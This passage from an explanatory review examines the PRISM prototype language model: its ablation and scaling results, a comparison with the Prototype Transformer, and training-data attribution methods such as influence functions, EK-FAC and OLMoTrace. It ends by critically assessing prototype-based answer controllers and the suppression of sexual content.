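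### What the extra losses achieve

Ley and colleagues varied the settings of a 124-million-parameter PRISM on TinyStories. Unless the first column says otherwise, the models in the table have 1,024 prototypes, 16 active per position, and the standard strength for the two pulls. The removal tests leave out either the residual or the prototypes' reconstruction and leave the other unchanged. The last column measures how specific the prototypes are. It is the average rank of the actual next token in the active prototypes' signatures, weighted by each prototype's contribution, so lower is better.

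| Setting | Loss | Coverage | Loss added without residual | Loss added without prototypes | Rank of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulls | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 0.610 | 7.921 | 61.6 |
| Mild pulls | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 0.610 | 8.085 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 15.4 |
| Strong pulls | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 0.726 | 7.970 | 11.7 |
| 8 active | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 5.3 |
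| 64 active | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 43.1 |
| 4,096 prototypes | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 0.569 | 8.412 | 8.1 |

The pulls raise the average cosine between a prototype and its best match in the validation text from 0.179 to 0.987, while increasing perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by less than 1 per cent. Without them, a training passage displayed beside a prototype would have little to do with its vector. In one sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the pulls, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them.

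The removal tests show that the residual is small, but not that the model needs prototypes that resemble real text. Ley and colleagues conclude that the prototypes account for most of the prediction, because removing them adds about 8 to the loss. This nearly destroys the model's ability to predict, since guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. But removing the vectors adds almost as much when there are no pulls and the vectors resemble nothing in the data. In both cases, the reconstruction loss alone makes ẑ close to z, and removing anything close to z would ruin the prediction.

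Removing the residual raises the loss from 1.251 to 1.887 and nearly doubles perplexity, from about 3.5 to 6.6. So in the standard setting, the sixteen prototypes alone predict the next token much less well than the complete model. An explanation that lists all sixteen with their exact contributions can still omit something the prediction depended on.

Choosing the number of active prototypes involves a trade-off. With 64, removing the residual adds only 0.196, but the list is four times as long and its prototypes are much less specific. With 8, the list is short and specific, but removing the residual adds 0.951. The standard setting can give poor results. In one published example, a sentence about a dragon, the prototype that contributed most favoured "story", "bird", "and" and "new", and the average rank was 360. With 8 active, the top prototype favoured "dragon", "knight" and "king",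 and the average rank fell to 6.7.

A larger set of prototypes also made them more specific, but coverage fell from 0.987 to 0.823 with 4,096 prototypes. Part of the reason may be that prototypes that rarely reach the top 16 would get little pull. Ley and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

### Effects on the backbone

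The pulls act on the backbone as well as on the prototypes, since both can move to bring an activation and a prototype together. Ley and colleagues looked for evidence of this effect by checking whether two positions in a text shared any active prototype. In the standard PRISM, 26.8 per cent of randomly chosen pairs shared none, compared with 6.6 per cent in the model without pulls.

This is an improvement, but 73 per cent of pairs still shared a prototype. If all 1,024 prototypes were used equally often, two random selections of 16 would overlap only about 22 per cent of the time. Some prototypes must be active at a large share of positions, whatever the text is about, and these help little in explaining any particular prediction.

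In the standard PRISM, positions with similar final activations shared prototypes about 36.5 per cent more often than random pairs. Without the pulls, the difference was under 1 per cent. PRISM's activations were also easier for a separately trained sparse autoencoder to reproduce. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions added 0.262 to the loss, compared with 0.470 for an ordinary model. This is good evidence that the training changed the activations themselves, because the autoencoder did not use PRISM's prototypes.

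Another comparison measured how early in the backbone the pattern appears. In PRISM, the similarity of two activations at a late layer predicted fairly well whether the two positions would end up sharing prototypes, with an AUC that rose from 0.718 at layer 10 to 0.939 at the end. The ordinary model's AUC rose from 0.296 to 0.597 over the same layers. But sharing was measured with PRISM's own prototypes, which gave its activations an obvious advantage.

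### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to an ordinary TinyStories model they had already trained. They froze the backbone, attached 1,024 prototypes, and trained only the prototypes and the output matrix W. In some runs they also trained a small adapter between the backbone and the prototypes.

The loss in these runs was between 1.227 and 1.249, slightly lower than the 1.251 of the PRISM trained from scratch. The prototypes supplied 60 to 72 per cent of the positive support for the right token, compared with 94 per cent in the PRISM. But the highest coverage was 0.473, compared with 0.987 in the PRISM, and the run that reached it used the prototype pull without the token pull.

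Ley and colleagues present this as evidence for training the backbone and the prototypes together, and it is good evidence for their method of fitting. It doesn't rule out well-grounded prototypes for a finished model, because using 1,024 real activations as prototypes would give a coverage of 1. Doing so would increase the residual, but they didn't measure by how much. For archetypal sparse autoencoders on images, the equivalent increase was small.

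### Results at larger sizes

For the larger models, Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and an ordinary GPT-style model with the same backbone on the same text. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Nemotron data combine web text with code and scientific material. Accuracy is the average over seven standard multiple-choice tests.

| Data and number of tokens | Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, PRISM (%) |
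|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron, 10 billion | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |
| Nemotron, 50 billion | 1.6 billion | not reported | 15.26 | not reported | 49.75 |

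On FineWeb-Edu, the largest PRISM matches the ordinary model's accuracy, and its perplexity is 4.7 per cent higher. The gap is 10 to 14 per cent for the three smaller models. These results don't establish that the gap shrinks as models grow, because the largest model, which Ley and colleagues describe as "a later stronger run", also had different settings. It used 16,384 prototypes with 32 active and half-strength pulls, while the smaller ones used 8,192 prototypes with 256 active.

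The earlier run appears in Ley and Adebayo's account from December 2025. Judging by its parameter count, that model had 8,192 prototypes, like the smaller ones. Its loss was 2.837, against 2.724 for the ordinary model, a perplexity gap of about 12 per cent. The losses of the three smaller models and all the ordinary models match the later paper, so only the largest PRISM seems to have been retrained. With broadly similar settings, the gaps from smallest to largest were 10, 13, 14 and 12 per cent, with no clear trend. The later run's better result suggests that more prototypes, fewer of them active, and gentler pulls work well at this size, but the ordinary model was not retrained.

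Ley and Adebayo summarised the same early results by saying that PRISM stays within 5 per cent of ordinary models on validation loss. Since perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, a 5 per cent increase from a loss of 2.72 raises perplexity by almost 15 per cent.

The Nemotron results are less favourable. With equal data, PRISM's accuracy is 2.35 points lower than the ordinary model's and its perplexity is 15 per cent higher. PRISM keeps improving with more data, but it takes roughly five times as much training text to reach 49.75 per cent accuracy, just above the ordinary model's 49.67. Ley and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary model trained on more than 10 billion tokens, which would presumably have improved too.

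Perplexity is a better guide to these gaps than the test scores, because models of this size do poorly on some of the tests. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50 per cent, none exceeded 54. PRISM's average on Nemotron even fell between 10 and 20 billion tokens, mostly because its score on one yes-or-no test dropped 6 points.

The gap must come from the additional losses, which compete with next-token prediction in training the backbone. It can't come from passing the output through a few prototypes, because the residual restores whatever they miss.

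The prototype layer itself adds little overhead. In the largest model, it adds 1.7 per cent to the number of parameters, lowers training speed from 41,500 to 40,400 tokens a second, and raises peak memory from 49.1 to 50.9 gigabytes. In the smallest model, 16,384 prototypes would add 10 per cent to the parameters.

Coverage also stayed high, at 0.94 or more for all the models in the table. Ley and colleagues list the reconstruction errors of these models but not how much worse the models predict without the residual. That was the most useful figure from the TinyStories tests, and it would matter most for these models.

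A model of 1.6 billion parameters is small. The Llama model in which Ying and colleagues compared probes has 70 billion. Guide Labs has itself released a larger interpretable model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. According to Dataconomy, it relies on a "concept layer" that sorts data into traceable categories during training, which is a different design from PRISM's. It is not yet known how much accuracy a model of that size or larger would lose by using prototypes.

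### Prototypes in place of attention

Some papers use "prototype" for things that do not stand for training cases. *PROTOCODE* (Bodla and Yang, 2025) uses it for example programs in a code-writing model's prompt. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for trained parameter vectors that replace attention in carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones.

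Each layer of their model has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel. When the model reads a token, it takes the dot product of the token's activation with every prototype and turns the results into shares with a softmax. These shares determine how much of the token's information enters each channel. The channel stores a running average in which older tokens count for less:

channel average at position i = Σⱼ β^(i−j) wⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ β^(i−j) wⱼ

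The sums cover all earlier positions j, where vⱼ is the information from token j, wⱼ is its share for this channel, and β is a learned number between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.9, the token two places back had a share of 0.8, and the last token 0.1. Their weights are 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the older token has 88 per cent of their combined weight in the average. A second set of dot products, based on the current token, determines how much the model reads from each channel.

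The value of β determines the length of a channel's memory. A token's weight halves after about 7 further tokens if β is 0.9, and after about 69 if it is 0.99. Yordanov and colleagues found that channels with short memories tended to handle local elements such as punctuation.

The two designs have opposite strengths. In the Prototype Transformer, all information from earlier tokens has to pass through the channels, so removing the prototypes would change the output. But no training loss draws the prototypes towards real activations, and researchers work out what each one represents afterwards, from the passages that activate it most. PRISM's prototypes lie close to real activations, but its output can be computed without them.

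The Prototype Transformer also loses more accuracy. At the largest size tested, with 12 layers and a data set of 250 million tokens, its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a LLaMA-style model with ordinary attention. These figures are not comparable with PRISM's because the Prototype Transformer's vocabulary has only 16,000 tokens. However, a language model acting as judge rated its writing above the LLaMA-style model's. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length.

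In small models, extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens worsened the Prototype Transformer's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the LLaMA-style model improved slightly. Yordanov and colleagues suspect that the channels are too narrow to hold everything in a long text. Doubling the width of the model's activations helped most.

Yordanov and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to judge how clearly each prototype represented one theme, based on the ten passages that activated it most. The prototypes averaged 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the better set of sparse autoencoder features from the LLaMA-style model and 3.2 for a null model. GPT-5.1 also counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, so most prototypes do not represent a single concept. They warn against relying too heavily on the labels.

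They then switched off individual channels to see whether the model used the concepts. Switching off a prototype associated with New Zealand lowered the probability of that name by an average of 10 per cent relative to its original value. The results for a prototype that seemed to represent women were less consistent. When they blocked information from entering its channel, the probability of the word "women" in one sentence fell from 3.2 to 2.7 per cent, a relative drop of 16.6 per cent. In the other four sentences, the relative change was less than 4 per cent, and in two of them the probability rose.

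## Tracing and changing outputs through prototypes

Ley and colleagues designed PRISM partly to find out which training text made a given output likely, a task called training data attribution. A company might need to know this if its model makes a false claim or repeats copyrighted text. The most direct method is to remove a passage from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether the output becomes less likely. Doing this for every passage would take millions of training runs, so researchers estimate the result instead.

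### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how removing one training example would change the model's loss on a query, such as a sentence the model has written. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

influence = ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The gradient ∇L(query) measures how much the loss on the query would change if each parameter moved slightly, and ∇L(example) does the same for the training example. The Hessian matrix H measures curvature, which is how sharply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Removing one example barely moves the parameters in directions of high curvature, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The inverse of H therefore gives those directions less weight. A positive result means that removing the example would make the query less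 likely.

Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 8 and 0.5, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (4, 0) and example B has (0, 1). The dot product with the query's gradient is 4 for A and 1 for B. Dividing by the curvature changes these scores to 4/8 = 0.5 for A and 1/0.5 = 2 for B, so B has more influence.

The calculation becomes impractical in a real network. For a model with 124 million parameters, H has about 15 quadrillion entries. Each training passage also has its own gradient of 124 million numbers, so storing the gradients for a million passages would mean storing 124 trillion numbers.

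The result is also sensitive to errors in approximating H. The condition number of H, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest, is 16 in the example above. Ley and colleagues cite a standard bound under which a 1 per cent error in approximating H could cause an error of about 16 per cent in the result. In large networks the ratio is far higher. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which Sindlinger and colleagues note is rarely true of neural networks. The usual corrections make H invertible but change what the formula estimates. Even exact retraining gives a noisy answer, because the effect of removing an example varies between training runs.

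EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the curvature, uses a separate block for each layer and ignores interactions between layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to large language models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

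### Tests with known sources

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training a second model without any of the training sentences that had a certain property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, so the removed sentences had probably taught the full model the answer. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

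The best result was 86 per cent, for sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts, the best result was 35 per cent. When K-FAC, a method closely related to EK-FAC, was applied to a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France. Another 66 per cent mentioned just one. These sentences may still have helped the model learn the fact, but a reader would not accept them as its source.

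Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. EK-FAC found 70 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45 per cent when it appeared in 50. BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names. Comparing the model's final-layer activations did poorly.

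Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes. The evidence in a document often lies in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual loss, cross-entropy, also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability of the right token, the gradient of cross-entropy is 1 − p times the gradient of an alternative loss based on the odds. At p = 0.99, it is a hundredth as large, even though that token may be the one that states the fact.

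They also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retrained the model. With the standard EK-FAC score, this lowered the model's factual accuracy by 30 per cent. With both causes corrected, the drop was 46 per cent, so the corrected ranking was better at finding documents the model had depended on.

### Restricting the calculation to prototypes

PRISM's attribution score ignores the backbone and depends only on how the query and the training text would shift the prototypes. In a PRISM with 124 million parameters, the 4,096 prototypes contain about 3.1 million numbers, 2.5 per cent of the size of the backbone.

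The larger saving comes from sparsity, because each position in the training text affects only the prototypes that were active there, perhaps 16 of them. Ley and colleagues therefore run the training text through the model in advance and store a short record for each position: which prototypes were active, their similarity scores, the next token, and a summary of the tokens the prototypes predicted. Answering a new query then requires only these records.

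If we leave out the terms for PRISM's two pulls, which draw prototypes and activations together, the cheapest version of the score simplifies to

score = (e_query · e_training) × Σ aᵢbᵢ / Dᵢ

The sum runs over the prototypes active at both positions. For each one, aᵢ and bᵢ are its similarity scores at the query and training positions, and Dᵢ is its stiffness, a single number used in place of the curvature. Each e is the prediction error at one of the two positions, which is the average output vector of the predicted tokens minus the output vector of the actual next token. If the errors have a dot product of 4 and the positions share one prototype, with similarity scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and a stiffness of 2, the score is 4 × (0.6 × 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A training position that shares no active prototype with the query scores zero.

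A passage therefore ranks highly if it activates the same prototypes as the query and calls for a similar token. This is a reasonable definition of relevant text, but it may have the weakness that Yu and colleagues found, because e shrinks towards zero for tokens that the prototypes predict confidently.

A more basic problem is that the score measures an effect that does not occur in the model. PRISM's residual cancels out any movement of a prototype, so Ley and colleagues hold the residual fixed to get a non-zero influence. Actually removing a passage and retraining the model would change the output through the backbone and the output matrix, but the score does not measure either of these effects.

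### The theorem about curvature

The score that takes little compute works only if a pull on one prototype mostly moves that prototype and not the others. Ley and colleagues prove a theorem about when this holds, which splits the curvature for the prototypes into two parts. One part links prototypes that are active together, because they reconstruct the same activations and a change in one affects what the others need to supply. The other part comes from the two pulls and acts on each prototype separately, tying it to its own neighbourhood of training text.

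For example, suppose two prototypes each have a spring of stiffness 1, and the link between them adds a matrix of ones. The total curvature is 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. A push of size 1 on the first prototype moves it by 0.67 and the second by −0.33, half as far. If the springs have stiffness 9, the same push moves the first by 0.101 and the second by −0.010, a tenth as far. Stronger clustering therefore keeps more of each effect within one prototype, which makes dividing by a single number per prototype a better approximation.

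Measurements on small PRISM models support this. As Ley and colleagues strengthened the pulls, the condition number of the matrix that describes the remaining links fell from about 62 million to 456. But the links did not disappear, and the most connected 5 per cent of prototypes still accounted for 65 per cent of the joint activity with strong clustering, down from 95 per cent without clustering.

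The theorem also assumes that the same prototypes stay active, and keep the same similarity scores in the reconstruction, while the prototypes move. This assumption is harmless for tiny changes, but retraining can alter both the scores and which prototypes are active. The theorem leaves out the next-token loss and the whole backbone, so it does not show that the curvature of the whole language model is simple.

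### Speed and accuracy of PRISM's attribution

Ley and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter PRISM trained on TinyStories. They ranked training sequences for five query contexts, averaging over four to eight target tokens in each. The cached score, which takes less compute, kept about 80 per cent of the sequences that the full prototype score placed in its top 5 per cent. Both scores come from the same method, so this figure measures how closely the cached score approximates the full one, not how often the method finds the right sequences.

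Ley and colleagues compared the prototype ranking with only one outside method, EK-FAC. They report that the two rankings overlapped substantially, and that the overlap grew when the prototype score took curvature into account. They call EK-FAC a reference, not the ground truth. Given EK-FAC's results in the tests with known sources, agreement with it is only moderate evidence that a ranking is right.

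On the same graphics processor, the cached score answered a query 470 times as fast as EK-FAC. Without the stored records, the prototype score was only about twice as fast, so nearly all of the gain comes from processing the training text in advance. The 470-fold figure excludes the time needed to create the records. EK-FAC's gradients can also be compressed and stored, but when Ley and colleagues gave them the same storage space as PRISM's records, the gradients lost more of the original ranking.

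The missing test is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain with the same settings, and check whether the loss on the output rises, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes. This would be feasible for a model of PRISM's size. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for their entire project, which included training several models of up to GPT-2 medium size on as many as 5.6 billion tokens.

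Ley and colleagues reply that retraining is not the only valid standard, because one can also ask which components of a finished model a training example and an output share. That is a fair question, but their paper starts with a different one, which is what training data made an output likely. Someone deciding whom to pay for training data, or which documents to delete, needs an answer to the original question.

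*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. An auditor should therefore compare several methods before accepting a claim about where an output came from.

### Exact matches in OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces outputs by searching for word sequences that appear both in a model's reply and in its training data, without using gradients or prototypes. It works with the OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of these, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

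The search is fast because Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each reply, the system finds the longest sequences that occur word for word in the data. It estimates how common each sequence is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens in the reply. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each sequence and ranks them with BM25. For replies averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds.

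An outsider can check a match by reading the document, which makes this the easiest kind of tracing to verify. But a match need not have caused the output, and Liu and colleagues say users should not assume that it did or treat the documents as evidence that the reply is true. In an early version, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance rating of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. In preliminary tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did for snippets longer than 15 tokens. Renaming the variables was enough to break up the matching sequences.

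PRISM can retrieve passages that share no wording with the output, because it compares activations. But it has to be trained with prototypes, whereas OLMoTrace works on any finished model whose full training data are available. Ley and colleagues tested attribution only on TinyStories, and they trained their largest PRISM on 50 billion tokens. OLMoTrace searched a collection about 90 times that size. No one has shown by retraining that either system identifies the text that caused an output.

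### Reweighting prototypes

Ley and colleagues also tried to correct PRISM's answers by changing how much each prototype counts. They froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and fitted a small linear model, which they call a controller, for each multiple-choice test. The controller keeps the language model's original score for each answer and adds a correction based on the active prototypes. It learns the corrections from the test's training questions.

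For comparison, they fitted the same kind of controller to the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's final activations. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly.

| Test | PRISM alone | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | 43.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | 34.20 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | 29.44 |
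| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | 56.58 |
| Mean | 40.58 | 43.30 | 40.90 |

The prototype controller gained an average of 2.72 points and the autoencoder controller 0.32, although the autoencoder did slightly better on HellaSwag. More than half of the prototype controller's total gain came from ARC Easy, and it gained an average of 1.5 points on the other three tests. Ley and colleagues excluded tests with only two answer choices from the mean because neither controller consistently improved results on them.

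The comparison favours the prototypes, which were trained with the model on 10 billion tokens, while the autoencoder was trained on only 10 million. A linear probe on the full activation, fitted to the same questions, would have been a useful further control. If the probe gained as much, the improvement would come from fitting to the test's training questions and would not depend on prototypes.

In one example, PRISM was asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, and it chose "white light". The controller corrected the answer to "heat" by reducing the weight of a prototype for colours and raising the weights of two for electricity and heat. The training passages near the electricity prototypes explain that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. This correction is easier to follow than a change to thousands of weights, but it does not show that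 PRISM learned the fact from those passages.

Ley and colleagues say these examples demonstrate that prototypes are "causal handles". But the controller is closer to a linear probe, because it reads the prototype activations and adds its own correction to the answer score. As with any probe, its success does not show that PRISM used the information in those activations, and the errors it corrected suggest that PRISM often did not use it well.

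### Suppressing prototypes

To make PRISM write less sexual content, Ley and colleagues compared each prototype's most favoured tokens with a list of keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. While the model wrote, they changed the token scores at every step by

−5 × Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

where the sum covers the flagged prototypes, and aᵢ and Wpᵢ are a prototype's similarity score and signature, as before.

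This intervention does more than delete the prototypes' contributions. If a flagged prototype was adding 1.2 points to a token's score, deleting it would subtract 1.2, but the intervention subtracts 6. It also applies to flagged prototypes that were not among the 32 active ones, if their similarity is above zero. Ley and colleagues stress that they do not ban any words, but they chose the prototypes by each one's favoured words, and the intervention lowers those words' scores whenever the context resembles a flagged prototype. Subtracting points directly from the same words would have been a useful comparison.

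They generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one with suppression and one without, from prompts designed to elicit sexual content. Another language model rated each text for sexual content and quality, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The average sexual-content score fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the quality scores were almost the same, at 1.010 and 1.003.

| Score without suppression | Number of texts | Scored 0 with suppression |
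|---|---|---|
| 0 (little or none) | 17,170 | 15,110 (88%) |
| 1 (restrained) | 32,275 | 26,754 (83%) |
| 2 (explicit or sustained) | 555 | 475 (86%) |

None of the 555 most explicit texts kept a score of 2. But these were only about 1 per cent of the texts, and most of the fall in the average came from texts with a score of 1. The judge's instructions for that score include clinical, survey and policy discussions of sexuality, so the intervention may have removed a lot of legitimate writing. The average also doesn't show the increases, since 2,060 texts that had scored 0 scored higher with suppression.

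The keyword search also flagged prototypes that were not about explicit content. One of them favours "woman", "girl", "female", "transgender" and "lesbian". Suppressing it could make the model worse at writing about women or gay people in ordinary contexts, and an average over prompts about sexual content would not show this. Ley and colleagues acknowledge the false positives and leave stricter selection for later work.

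The quality score is also coarse. In one published pair, the suppressed version turned into a garbled passage about camera modes, and the judge gave both versions a 1. With a strength of −20 instead of −5, sexual content almost disappeared but quality fell sharply.

### The output layer and the backbone

These experiments show that an owner can change PRISM's output through prototypes with little effort and no retraining. Adding points to tokens or subtracting them necessarily changes the tokens' probabilities. The useful empirical finding is that a small, easily chosen group of prototypes changed the subject of the text without making it noticeably worse, according to the judge.

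The interventions leave every weight in the backbone unchanged, so it still computes the same activation for the same preceding text. Its input changes only after the model outputs a different word. Anyone with access to the weights could switch off the suppression and recover the original behaviour. The interventions also leave the residual unchanged, and it may carry the same information as the suppressed prototypes.

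Ley and colleagues make a stronger claim when they describe suppression as "effectively removing the impact of given data subsets". To test it, they would have to train another PRISM without the relevant text and compare its outputs with those of the suppressed model. Subtracting points at the output doesn't change the backbone, which could have learned different things about many other subjects if the text had been left out of training.

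Nobody outside the team appears to have published a replication of the attribution, controller or suppression results. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies the backbone more directly. It traces which training data helped form particular circuits, then changes those data to check the effect. Ley and colleagues propose also placing prototypes inside the backbone, so that an analyst could ask which earlier prototypes led to the ones active at the output.
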